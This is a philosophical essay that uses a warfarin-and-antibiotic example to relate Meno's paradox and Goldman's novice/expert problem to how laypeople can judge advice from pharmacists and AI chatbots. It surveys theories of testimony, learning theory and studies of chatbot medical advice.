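# Meno's paradox and how a layperson can verify what experts and AI systems say

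## The novice's problem and how it resembles Meno's paradox

The novice's problem is a puzzle in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. A novice is someone who lacks the knowledge to assess claims in a given field, even if they are an expert in another. Novices rely on specialists in medicine, law and most other technical matters, and many now put the same questions to AI systems. But checking what a specialist says seems to require the knowledge the novice lacks, and so does checking that the speaker is a specialist at all. The problem goes back to Plato, who posed it about doctors and impostors. He also presented a more general puzzle, Meno's paradox, about how anyone can search for what they do not know.

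Suppose a woman has taken warfarin for years. Warfarin slows blood clotting, and because too much causes bleeding and too little allows clots, her clinic regularly measures how long her blood takes to clot, reported as the INR. She is prescribed an antibiotic, co-trimoxazole, and wonders whether she may take it. A pharmacist and a chatbot both tell her that it strengthens warfarin, but the pharmacist says she should ring her doctor and ask for a different antibiotic, while the chatbot says she may take it if someone checks her INR closely.

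Co-trimoxazole, a combination of trimethoprim and sulfamethoxazole, does interact with warfarin. According to *Warfarin and Antibiotics* (Vega, Smith and colleagues, 2023), researchers think it inhibits CYP2C9, an enzyme that breaks warfarin down, and disrupts the gut bacteria that make vitamin K, which the body needs for clotting. In most of the studies the paper reviews, the increase in serious bleeding was twofold to fivefold, depending on the patients and the comparison.

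Professional advice varies more on what to do about it. On the label for Bactrim, a brand of co-trimoxazole, the US drug regulator, the FDA, advises doctors to monitor clotting in patients who take both drugs. The Irish health service, the HSE, gives much the same advice in its *Trimethoprim and co-trimoxazole drug interactions table*. Hadas Fischer and colleagues, whose 2010 study is the subject of Global Family Doctor's *Increased risk of bleeding during warfarin therapy with cotrimoxazole*, urged doctors to prescribe another antibiotic whenever possible. So reputable sources support each of the patient's advisers, though she is in no position to know that.

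### Meno's question

In Plato's *Meno*, Meno tries several times to tell Socrates what virtue is and fails each time. Socrates says that he does not know either, and proposes that they look for the answer together. Meno objects with three questions (80d, in W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation). He asks how Socrates will look for a thing when he knows nothing at all about its nature, and which of the things he does not know he will look for. He then asks, if Socrates does come across it, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?"

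Socrates restates this as a dilemma (80e). A man cannot inquire into what he knows, because he has no need to. He also cannot inquire into what he does not know, because he does not know what to inquire about. Since he either knows a thing or does not, he cannot inquire into anything.

The historian of philosophy Gail Fine finds two difficulties in Meno's questions, according to the review of her book *The Possibility of Inquiry* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The "Targeting Objection" is that someone who has no idea what a thing is has nothing to aim at when starting a search. The "Recognition Objection" is that someone who did not know the thing beforehand could stumble on it and fail to realise that it was what they were looking for. Socrates' dilemma keeps only the first difficulty and leaves out Meno's phrase "at all". Fine thinks the objections have force only against someone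 whose mind is a complete blank about the thing.

The patient can start her search. She knows the names of both drugs, can state her question, and knows to ask a pharmacist. (If she had never heard that an antibiotic can interfere with warfarin, she might not have asked anyone, and she would have faced the first difficulty too.) Her difficulty is with recognition, because she cannot tell from the chatbot's answer whether it is right. If the chatbot had said that the two drugs were perfectly safe together, the reply might have read just as smoothly.

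The patient seems better placed than Meno in one respect. Meno and Socrates are both ignorant and have nobody to ask, but she has heard from two sources that may well know the answer. She can therefore ask about the sources instead of the pharmacology.

### Telling a doctor from a pretender

Alvin Goldman traces that question to Plato's *Charmides* in *Experts* (2001), a paper on how laypeople should choose between experts who disagree. He does not mention the *Meno* when he poses the problem.

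In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. Lamb, 1927), Socrates and Critias try to define temperance. Critias has called it a "science of science", by which he means knowing what one knows and what one does not. Socrates argues that a person with only this knowledge could not tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one (170d-171c). Medicine differs from other sciences in its subject, health and disease, so anyone testing a doctor must ask whether he speaks truly and acts rightly about health and disease. Nobody can investigate either question without knowing medicine, so only another doctor can run the test. The temperate man will learn at most that the person has some science or other. Socrates extends the point to every craft: "one will only distinguish one's fellow-artist, as craftsmen usually can."

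Socrates says that if people could tell who has knowledge, they would leave to those who have it whatever they could not do themselves, and households and cities would run without error. But he tells Critias that a science for identifying those who know is nowhere to be found.

This is much closer to the patient's problem than anything in the *Meno*, because the task is now to recognise a person who has the knowledge. The argument is also narrower than it looks, because Socrates considers only one way of testing a doctor, which is to judge each of his statements and treatments on its medical merits. He does not ask whether somebody ignorant of medicine could count how many of the doctor's patients recover, or find out what other doctors think of him. He is also asking what it would take to establish whether a man has the knowledge he claims, and a patient who only wants to do better than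 chance may need less.

### Experts, novices and their statements

Goldman's definitions let us state the problem for any field, not just medicine. He defines an expert as someone who has far more true beliefs in a field than most people do, and the skill to use them on new questions. An expert must also have a substantial body of truths, so someone who merely avoids a few of the false beliefs that nearly everyone else holds about a subject is not an expert. Someone whom many people believe to be an expert is a "reputational expert", and may or may not be a real one.

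Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert", which covers someone who knows the evidence in a field thoroughly, and knows what its leading researchers think of it, but is largely wrong on the main questions. This sense is relevant to chatbots because one could reproduce the literature on anticoagulants accurately and still give the patient bad advice. Whether a chatbot has beliefs is disputed, but "true answers" can stand in for "true beliefs" here.

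Goldman's novice is a person who has no opinions in the field, or too little confidence in them to use them in judging the experts. A scientist assessing a colleague, by contrast, can start by comparing the colleague's views with her own. Goldman also stipulates that the novice can't learn the subject before she has to decide, because she lacks the time, money or ability. The woman with the prescription, for example, lacks the time because she has to decide tonight.

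She has to rely on testimony, which is someone's statement that something is so, taken as a reason to believe it. She can treat the chatbot's answer in the same way. Goldman divides the statements in an expert's testimony into esoteric and exoteric ones. Esoteric statements belong to the field of expertise, and the novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether they are true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and she may be able to find out whether they are true, at once or later. "Sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9" is esoteric for the patient because she does not know what the words mean. "This antibiotic will make you bleed more easily" is also esoteric, although she understands every word. "The FDA's label for Bactrim includes a warning about warfarin" is exoteric because she can look up the label and read it.

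### The argument in three premises

With these terms the puzzle becomes an argument:

1. Telling whether a specialist claim is true takes the specialist's knowledge (the claim premise).
2. Telling whether someone is an expert takes that same knowledge (the source premise).
3. A belief is justified only if the believer can check either the claim or its source (the justification premise).
4. A novice, by definition, lacks the specialist's knowledge.
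5. So a novice can check neither the claim (from 1 and 4) nor its source (from 2 and 4).
6. So no novice is justified in believing a specialist claim (from 3 and 5).

The argument is valid. K stands for "she has the specialist's knowledge", C for "she can check the claim", S for "she can check the source" and J for "she is justified in believing the claim". The three premises are C → K, S → K and J → (C or S). If J were true, C or S would be true, and either would imply K. But K is false, so J is false.

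The conclusion does not follow if any one of the three premises is removed. Without the claim premise, C can be true while K is false. For example, a man who knows nothing about locks can turn a key to check a locksmith's claim that it opens his door. Without the source premise, S can be true while K is false. In Goldman's courtroom example, a juror who did not see the crime can learn from other people whether an eyewitness was at the scene, and from a test how good the witness's eyesight is. Without the justification premise, J can be true while C, S and K are all false, for example if people have a standing right to believe what others tell them. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject at least one premise, but can choose which.

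Each of the premises is reasonable. If the patient tried to get around the claim premise by starting the tablets and seeing how she felt, three good days would be little evidence that they were safe for her. In a study by Schelleman and colleagues that Vega and colleagues review, the odds of a hospital admission for gut bleeding were 1.46 times normal in the first five days on the antibiotic and 2.54 times normal from the sixth day to the tenth. Reading the research herself may not help her much more. Suppose the pharmacist suggests amoxicillin instead. Vega and colleagues describe it in one passage as having no significant observed interaction with warfarin, but in another they report many cases in which patients on both drugs bled or had a raised INR. Unlike a pharmacologist, the patient does not know how to weigh case reports against a population study.

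As for the source premise, researchers who test chatbots on warfarin do much what Socrates described. Erkan, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT and Gemini in warfarin counseling*, put forty patients' questions to the two systems and had four cardiovascular surgeons rate the answers. Khan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions*, compared chatbots' answers with a set that cardiologists helped to develop. In both studies, examining the source required medical knowledge. The surgeons rated ChatGPT's answers slightly higher for scientific adequacy (4.38 against 4.17 out of 5) and Gemini's slightly higher for clarity (4.69 against 4.48). The gaps are small, but clarity is the quality a patient could have judged for herself, and the system that scored higher on it scored lower on adequacy.

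The weakest point in the argument is probably the word "check", which has to mean the same thing throughout. If checking a claim means settling it, the claim and source premises look strong, but the justification premise is far too demanding, since hardly anybody settles a claim before believing it. If checking means getting some evidence for or against the claim, the justification premise is reasonable, but it is no longer obvious that a novice can get no evidence about a drug or a pharmacist. Goldman uses this weaker standard when he asks whether a novice can justifiably give one expert more credence than another. He does not argue for outright scepticism, but he does not claim to overcome it completely either.

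### Two rival experts and a single source

Goldman's own problem always involves two experts who contradict each other. The patient faces it when the pharmacist tells her to get a different antibiotic and the chatbot answers that she may take this one. The problem is different for the many chatbot users who have only the chatbot to consult.

The difference shows up in the role of defeaters, which are considerations that remove or weaken the justification for a belief. Goldman gives the example of a driver resting in a parked car with her eyes shut, who hears someone nearby call out the make and colour of each passing car. She has some reason to believe him until she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold. In another of his examples, someone in the street asserts a sophisticated piece of mathematics. The listener's justification for believing it depends heavily on whether the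 speaker turns out to be a mathematics professor she knows or a nine-year-old child.

When two experts disagree, each gives the patient a reason to doubt the other. She knows she cannot believe both, so she can infer that at least one is mistaken and that she should look further. Goldman observes that a default rule of believing what people say unless there is reason not to is no help to her here, because it favours both sides equally. With a single source, that rule might be all she needs, but nothing would prompt her to look further. If she had heard only the chatbot's claim that the two drugs were safe together, she would have had no contradiction to notice.

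A novice with rival sources has to rank them, and Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help her do it. If she has only one source, she has to decide whether it is good enough to act on. Ranking can't settle that question, because the better of two advisers may still be a poor one.

Novices with only one source are common enough to deserve as much attention as those with rival sources. In a poll by KFF (2026), a US health research organisation, 29% of American adults reported using AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Some of them will also have asked a doctor or pharmacist. But Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* found in a June 2026 survey that 15% of adults reported using chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor. At that stage, they may have no doctor's opinion to compare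 with the chatbot's answer.

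## How Meno's paradox is answered

Socrates answers Meno with a story about the soul and a lesson in geometry. Later philosophers mostly dropped the story and looked for other ways to explain how people find out what they do not know. Most of their accounts show how a search can begin, but the patient on warfarin also needs help recognizing a correct answer.

### Recollection and the geometry lesson

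In Plato's *Meno* (81c-d), Socrates reports a teaching of priests and poets that the soul is immortal, has been born many times and has learned everything. On this view, what people call learning is remembering. Because everything in nature is related, someone who remembers one thing can go on to discover the rest, so nobody who inquires is wholly ignorant of what they are looking for.

To demonstrate this, Socrates calls over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never been taught geometry, and draws a square with sides two feet long. Its area is 2 × 2 = 4 square feet. He asks the boy how long the sides would be if the area were doubled to eight square feet.

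The boy answers four feet, since he assumes that doubling the area means doubling the side. Socrates draws the larger square, and the boy sees that the original fits into it four times. The larger square's area is 4 × 4 = 16, twice what it should be. The right side must be longer than two feet and shorter than four, so he tries three. That gives an area of nine, and he agrees that this is wrong too. When Socrates asks again, the boy says he does not know.

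More guessing like this would not have helped the boy. Ratcliffe, Stone and Tschantz point out in *The Geometry in Plato's Meno* (2021) that the side he needs is √8 feet, or about 2.83, and that √8 is irrational, so no whole number or fraction equals it exactly. They think Plato knew this, because Socrates tells the boy that he can point to the line if he would rather not work out its length.

Socrates then adds three more squares of the original size to make one big square, and draws a diagonal across each of the four so that the diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts a square of four square feet into two halves of two square feet each. The tilted square contains four of these halves, so its area is 4 × 2 = 8 square feet, twice the area of the original. Its side is the diagonal of the original square.

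The boy recognises his mistakes, and then the right answer, by counting and multiplying small numbers, which he could do before Socrates arrived. He does not know which line he is looking for, but he knows that it has to produce an area of eight, and he can work out what area each line produces. His check is incomplete, because he agrees that the four diagonals are equal but never looks at the corners, and a lopsided diamond also has four equal sides. He does not think of the diagonal himself. Socrates draws it for him, which makes it hard to accept Socrates' claim that he only asks questions.

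Socrates credits the boy with true opinions rather than knowledge at this stage. The opinions have only been "stirred up in him, like a dream" (85c), he says, and the boy will understand them exactly once someone has asked him the same questions repeatedly in different forms.

The patient can't work out the answer as the boy does. Socrates claims the boy could do the same in every branch of knowledge, but he demonstrates it only for geometry, where the boy can reach the answer from things he already accepts. Nothing the patient already accepts implies that co-trimoxazole slows the breakdown of warfarin. Researchers had to discover that by studying the drugs and the people who took them, and she couldn't reach it by answering questions. Even if her soul had learned it in an earlier life, she couldn't check a chatbot's claim by counting, as the boy could check his answer.

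### Knowing part of it in advance

Aristotle kept the idea that learners start with something but dropped the idea that they had lived before. The opening chapter of his *Posterior Analytics* describes a student who knows that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles, and who then meets a particular triangle he had not known existed. Aristotle says that before he met this triangle, the student "knows universally" that its angles add up to two right angles, but does not know it without qualification (Logic Museum translation). He adds that anyone who ignores this distinction faces the dilemma in the *Meno*, that a man learns either nothing or what he already knows.

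Aristotle also rejects a rival solution, which says that the student's earlier knowledge covered only the triangles he knew of. He objects that people prove theorems about every triangle, not just the ones they know of.

This helps the patient more than recollection does. Suppose her clinic told her years ago that any new antibiotic may destabilize her INR. That rule covers co-trimoxazole even if she has never heard of it, and she only needs to learn from the leaflet that it is an antibiotic. She would then have good reason to doubt a chatbot that assured her the two drugs could not interact. But the rule doesn't settle what her advisers disagree about. She also took the rule on the clinic's word, so she can rely on it only as far as she has reason to believe the clinic.

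In *All you wanted to know about Plato on Meno's Paradox*, an interview with Marshall, Gail Fine says that on Plato's view inquiry in this life requires no knowledge, not even of a rule, because relevant true beliefs are enough. Meno and Socrates believe that virtue is good and beneficial, and that certain people are virtuous. They can use those beliefs to look for what virtue is without knowing that any of them are true. She suggests that even roughly accurate beliefs may be enough. On her reading, Plato uses recollection to explain why people can make progress this way, and one can reject it and keep the rest of his answer.

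Fine also discusses two principles about what a searcher must know first. A "matching" principle requires the searcher to know the very thing they are looking for, while a "stepping stone" principle requires them only to know something suitably related to it. Both terms come from Lesley Brown's review of Dominic Scott's book *Plato's Meno*. Fine argues that any attempt to make the matching principle plausible turns it into the stepping stone principle. For example, someone who knows who John is but not where he is can use what they know about him to find him.

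Critics have asked whether this is Plato's whole reply. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds it odd that a puzzle that occupied great thinkers should have such an easy solution. Meno also seems to have already distinguished knowledge from true belief, since he later wonders why people value knowledge so much more. The reviewer for Bryn Mawr Classical Review objects that the position Fine attributes to Meno, that a person either knows a thing or has no thoughts about it at all, is arguably incoherent. These objections concern what Meno meant and how Plato answered him, and they give no reason to doubt that someone with a few true beliefs can begin to inquire.

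A description that fits only the right answer may not be enough to recognise it. Someone looking for a friend's house can recognise it by the number on the door if they know it is number 12. If they know only that their friend sleeps there, their description still fits just one house, but they could walk straight past it. The patient's description is of this second kind, because she is looking for whichever advice is least likely to leave her with a bleed or a clot.

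The patient does not need to become a pharmacologist to act well. Socrates says later in the *Meno* that a man with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will guide people there as well as a man who knows the way. But this helps only someone who has the correct opinion, and the patient has been given two opinions without knowing which is correct.

### A test held in advance

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, thought that nobody had solved the paradox. *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (Bradie, 1974) quotes his version, in which trying to solve a problem is absurd because people who know what they want to find have no problem left, and people who don't know have no hope of finding it. In a passage reproduced on Rekveld's website, Polanyi remarks that hardly anyone has ever accepted Plato's story of past lives. He adds that people still went on solving hard problems for two thousand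 years, even though the paradox seemed to show that this was meaningless or impossible.

Polanyi concluded that people must have tacit knowledge, knowledge they cannot put into words. Most of us can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how. In the same way, he thought, a scientist who sees a promising problem already senses how things nobody has yet connected might fit together. He believed this unstated sense guides the search.

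Bradie argued that Polanyi's version of the paradox can be refuted without appealing to tacit knowledge. Herbert Simon, who studied human decisions and wrote early AI programs, agreed in *Discussion* (1976). He said the mistake was the premise that if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem. He thought Bradie had refuted this premise with an example but had not explained why it is generally false.

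*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) sets out Simon's explanation. A problem is well posed when the searcher has a test for any proposed solution and a way to generate proposals. Simon's example was Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone looking for an exception can take the even numbers in order and try to split each one into two primes. For example, 28 is not an exception, because it is 5 + 23. The searcher knows exactly what an exception would be and could recognise one by arithmetic, but may search for a lifetime without finding one.

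The geometry lesson has the same structure. The boy proposes four feet and three feet, Socrates proposes the diagonal, and counting tests all three.

Some AI systems for mathematics also work this way. In AlphaProof, a neural network proposes steps in a proof, and a program called Lean checks mechanically whether the proof is valid. Chuma and colleagues report that the best agent in a later system, AlphaProof Nexus, solved 9 of 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. They think such results support Simon's claim that a test and a generator suffice. But Simon also held that search relies on rules of thumb that someone could in principle write down. They think the strongest systems are evidence against this, because learned weights that no one can translate into rules guide those systems. So something like Polanyi's tacit knowledge may matter for finding an answer, even if it isn't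 needed to recognise one.

This division of labour should help a novice, because the chatbot produces the proposals and she needs only the test. Even if she can't follow a proof, she can learn from Lean that it is valid, provided the formal statement means what she thinks it means. But a test settles only the question it was built for. In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote a short script that produced an equation involving the Gamma function, the zeta function and the golden ratio. The equation passed the machine check but amounts only to 1 + 1 = 2, and a reader who did not know the symbols might mistake it for a discovery.

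The patient has no equivalent of Lean. The closest is an INR test, which would show whether the antibiotic was strengthening her warfarin, but only after she had started taking it, which is too late to help her decide whether to start.

### Being right without being able to tell

Suppose someone decides to believe Goldbach's conjecture while she checks numbers for an exception. If the conjecture is true, she is right from the start, but no amount of checking will prove it. If it is false, she will eventually find an exception and change her mind once. She ends up with the right answer for good in both cases, but she can tell from her search that she has it only if the conjecture is false.

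Learning theory, a branch of mathematics, studies searches of this kind. E. Mark Gold laid the groundwork in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). In his model, a learner receives examples from an unknown set one at a time and, after each one, guesses which set they come from. Every member of the set eventually appears. The learner "identifies the set in the limit" if, from some point on, the guess is correct and never changes. The learner does not have to know when it has reached that point.

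Suppose the set contains the whole numbers from 1 up to some unknown number *n*. A learner can guess each time that *n* is the largest number seen so far. After seeing 3, 1 and 7, the learner guesses 7. Once *n* has appeared, the guess is right and stays right. But even after guessing 7 a thousand times in a row, the learner can't rule out that the next number will be 8.

If the set of all whole numbers is added to the candidates, no learner can achieve even this much in every case. Whoever supplies the examples can repeat 1 until the learner guesses the set containing only 1, then add 2 and repeat both numbers until the learner guesses the set of 1 and 2, and so on. If the learner at some stage never makes the expected guess, it fails on that finite set. If it always makes the expected guess, it will eventually see every whole number but never stop changing its guess, so it fails on the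 set of all whole numbers.

Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly applied learning theory to Plato's puzzle in "Thoroughly Modern Meno", a chapter in *Inference, Explanation, and Other Frustrations*, edited by Earman (1992). Meno asks how Socrates will know that he has found the thing he did not know. According to the theory, Socrates may not know that he has found it, but his inquiry can still succeed.

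More recent work asks the learner only to produce new members of the set, not to identify it, which can be easier. Li and colleagues note that a learner can do this in the limit for every countable collection of infinite candidate sets, but can't identify the set for every such collection.

Convergence is of little help to a novice. Someone who keeps the same adviser until the adviser makes an obvious mistake, and then moves to another, might eventually settle on a good one. But the theory puts no limit on how long this takes, and the patient has to decide tonight. She also won't have a reason to switch if bad advice does harm that she never connects with the advice.

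Except for convergence, these answers let a searcher recognize the right answer only if the searcher has a usable test, which is a way to check a proposed answer using what they already know, before they have to act on it. The boy can count, Aristotle's student can see that a figure has three sides, and anyone looking for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture can do arithmetic. Meno was therefore wrong to suggest that inquiry is impossible for the ignorant. But the patient has no such test for what she has been told about her tablets, just as the layman in the *Charmides* has none for doctors. Where a novice lacks a test, none of these answers refutes the claim premise, which is that telling whether a specialist claim is true takes the specialist's knowledge.

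### Not knowing what to mention

Starting can also be hard. Fine's answer requires a searcher to have relevant true beliefs and rely on them, but a person can have a relevant belief without realising it is relevant. The patient knows she takes warfarin, but if she had not realised that it mattered, she might have asked a chatbot only whether co-trimoxazole was a good treatment for her infection. A reply that was accurate for most people could have been dangerous for her.

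A randomised trial at Oxford shows how much can go wrong when a person consults a chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally turn to.

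When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Some of the loss happened before the chatbot answered. Bean and colleagues read a sample of thirty conversations and found that the first message in more than half left out important parts of the scenario. These participants had the whole scenario in front of them and still did not know which details to pass on. People who are really ill have no written scenario to copy from, although they know how they feel and may be more patient with follow-up questions.

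The rest of the loss came afterwards, when participants had to recognise the right answer, which is the difficulty Meno raised. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in between two-thirds and three-quarters of the conversations, about twice as often as the participants named one. Many people had the right answer on the screen, usually among several others, and did not pick it out. In one pair of conversations, two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in much the same words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have told from the reply alone whether the advice was good.

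All three models are from 2024 and several generations old, so the figures do not apply to today's chatbots. Still, greater medical knowledge would not have improved the participants' diagnoses much, since the models already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario. Their advice on what to do had more room for improvement. A chatbot that asked better questions might have helped more. A pharmacist who asks every customer what else they are taking will hear about the warfarin, whether or not the customer thinks it matters.

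## Accepting a claim on someone's word

The patient could simply believe the pharmacist. People often believe what others tell them, mostly without testing the claim or investigating the speaker, and it would be odd to call all of those beliefs unjustified. If some are justified even though the believer could check neither the claim nor its source, the justification premise is false.

### Knowing through an expert

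In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. In some cases he doubts he ever could. He struggled with first-year calculus, and thinks he may be unable to follow the evidence for relativity however long he studied.

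Hardwig's solution is that a layperson has good reasons to believe a claim if she has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The patient needs good reason to think that the pharmacist's advice comes from proper inquiry into how the drugs behave, but she doesn't need to understand what CYP2C9 does. Hardwig argues that anyone who denies this has to accept that people's beliefs become less rational as their society learns more, because each person can master a smaller share of the relevant evidence.

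He also holds that the layperson's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself. In his view, when the patient learns that her pharmacist has evidence that co-trimoxazole strengthens warfarin, the case for that claim gets no stronger. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects this because a good reason to trust the expert is evidence for what the expert says. That seems right if evidence is whatever should make a person more confident. A competent pharmacist is more likely to warn the patient about an interaction if there is one, so the warning should make her more confident that there is, even though it adds nothing to pharmacology.

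Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, who measured some 300,000 events to isolate 47 involving charmed particles. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how a given number in the paper was obtained. He concludes that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no individual does.

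Hardwig thinks a rational layperson will usually defer to the expert. She can raise an objection, but only the expert can judge whether it is good, and she may have to accept that it isn't even though it still seems good to her. She may refuse to defer if she has reason to think the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can examine the argument itself.

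It is hard to see how she gets good reasons to think that someone is an expert. Hardwig concedes that she will catch only the more obvious quacks, and that asking other doctors about her doctor extends her reliance on doctors. This concession comes close to the source premise. In a 1991 paper he called such trust "at least partially blind". Goldman sees a kind of scepticism in the word "blind", because it suggests that the layperson has no rational justification for trusting the expert, even if she can gain knowledge that way. Hardwig was more hopeful in the earlier paper, where he says that people can often find out who has carried out sustained inquiry into a question without knowing who has the right answer. That is a reason to doubt the source premise but not the justification premise, since his layperson still needs reasons for trusting her source.

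### A default right to believe

Other philosophers deny that she needs such reasons. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid held that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that they may rely on testimony much as they rely on their senses. C. A. J. Coady defended a similar view in 1992. Philosophers call this view non-reductionism because it does not reduce the right to believe testimony to evidence from observation, memory and inference.

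Tyler Burge stated the best-known version in 1993. Under his Acceptance Principle, a person may accept as true anything she understands that someone presents to her as true, "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". Richard Foley argued for a similar view. He distinguished the "fundamental" authority that every speaker starts with from the authority a speaker has because the hearer knows something in the speaker's favour.

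Burge calls the hearer's right an entitlement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* explains that someone can have an entitlement without understanding, or even being able to recognise, the facts it depends on. The idea appeals partly because small children and animals seem to know things without being able to give reasons. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, traces Burge's entitlement to an ability that reliably produces true beliefs when it works normally in normal conditions. People can learn from what they are told, just as they can learn by looking, without first proving that the source is reliable.

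A person can be entitled to believe something without knowing it. The patient may be in this position if the pharmacist is guessing and happens to be right. On Burge's view, whether she knows the answer also depends on the grounds that people further back in the chain had for what they said. Graham notes that Burge later allowed for cases in which nobody in the chain knows the claim, provided the chain as a whole is a good route to the truth.

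The main rival is reductionism, which goes back to David Hume. He thought people are justified in believing testimony because they have learned from experience that reports usually match the facts. The strongest argument against him is that nobody has enough of this experience. An adult has personally checked only a tiny fraction of the reports she believes, and a child believes adults before he can check much.

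Goldman is not convinced that children lack the evidence. A small child can hear someone talk about the furry cat and see that the speaker is looking at it. Goldman cites the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's proposal that children have a mental mechanism for detecting where other people are looking. A child could therefore learn from experience that people usually talk about what they are in a position to know. Goldman does not insist on this, partly because babies may already have to assume that people talk this way to work out what the words mean. Even if he is right, hearing people talk about cats and toys gives a child little evidence that pharmacists know about enzymes.

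Elizabeth Fricker asks less of the hearer than Hume does. The hearer must assess whether this speaker is sincere and competent on this occasion, and stay alert for signs of trouble, but need not show that testimony in general is reliable. Her best argument is that people lie, and they talk about things they know little about, so anyone who believes them without watching for this is gullible. Prijic Samarzija (2003) defends a similar moderate position. She accepts that people cannot pursue knowledge together without trusting each other, but holds that justified trust cannot be blind or uncritical.

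Non-reductionists reply that the default right they defend does not excuse gullibility, because any good reason for doubt can override it. A listener who sees that the mathematical claim came from a nine-year-old loses the right to believe it on the child's word. The two sides therefore agree about most speakers and disagree mainly about those the hearer knows nothing good or bad about. Fricker's test is also less useful for detecting an expert's mistakes than for detecting a liar's nervousness. The patient might notice that the pharmacist is evasive, but not that the pharmacist has mixed up two enzymes.

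A default right also cannot settle a conflict, as Goldman observed, because it favours both speakers equally. The patient's case is a little better, because the pharmacist and the chatbot agree that the antibiotic strengthens warfarin. If the default covers them both, she still has a right to believe this despite their dispute. But the default does not help her decide whether to take the tablets, because they disagree about that. Hardwig grants that a layperson faced with divided experts must suspend belief or choose on some nonrational basis, but even if the patient suspends belief, she must still either take the tablets tonight or leave them.

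### The speaker's responsibility

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman object that both camps treat what a speaker says too much like evidence. If the patient overheard the pharmacist muttering that the drugs interact, she would have a sign of what the pharmacist believed. But when the pharmacist tells her so, according to Moran, the pharmacist takes responsibility for the truth of the claim and thereby gives her a reason to believe it. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. This assurance view of testimony explains why people who act on a false assurance feel let down by the speaker as well as misinformed.

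But taking responsibility for a claim does not make it true, since an incompetent pharmacist can take full responsibility for bad advice. A customer who overhears the advice also seems to have as good a reason to believe it as the patient does. A defender could say that people are more careful when they will have to answer for a mistake, and this is probably true of pharmacists, who can lose their licences. But then the patient is relying on evidence that pharmacists are careful, which is what a reductionist would tell her to look for.

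### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Even if the patient is right to treat the pharmacist as an authority, she still has to decide what to do with her own opinions. Linda Zagzebski, who adapted Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, thinks the authority's verdict should replace them. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, illustrates this with Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing other reasons, such as being in a hurry or risking a fine. Zagzebski thinks a person may defer to someone's beliefs in this way if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by adopting them than by working things out herself.

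Raz's argument for this concerns track records. Suppose the pharmacist answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, the patient guesses 60 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 42 questions, with the pharmacist right on 36 and the patient right on 6. If the patient always follows the pharmacist, she will be right 90 times. If she overrules the pharmacist in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right only 75 times.

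Zagzebski also points to experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject has to predict each flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) if they cannot foresee the pattern.

Lackey replies that it is better to follow an authority except when one knows the authority is wrong than to follow it always. If the patient noticed in two of those hundred cases that the pharmacist had another customer's record open, and so knew that the answers were wrong, she could reject those answers and be right 92 times. To notice this, she must keep considering her own information. Lackey adds that even a policy of always following the authority would not require her to set her reasons aside. She could weigh them and find that the authority's word always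 outweighed them.

Zagzebski makes an exception for outrageous advice. If a doctor told a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, the patient could stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because she would trust her own belief about the pills more. Lackey asks how the advice could strike the patient as outrageous if she had already set aside everything else she knew about pills. Lackey also thinks the exception protects too few people. A member of a white supremacist group may conscientiously judge that its leaders are the best guides to the truth, because the group has shaped the beliefs she uses to judge them. When two authorities disagree, their verdicts cannot both replace a person's own reasons, and she has no reasons left for choosing between them.

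Lackey proposes that people treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is one piece of evidence among others, as jurors do when they hear experts from both sides. She also expects an expert to be able to answer questions. In one of her examples, an oncologist named Matilda tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Matilda has not seen the test results and is relying only on what a competent colleague told her. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know the diagnosis, but thinks she should not simply assert it as his doctor, because she could not explain or defend it.

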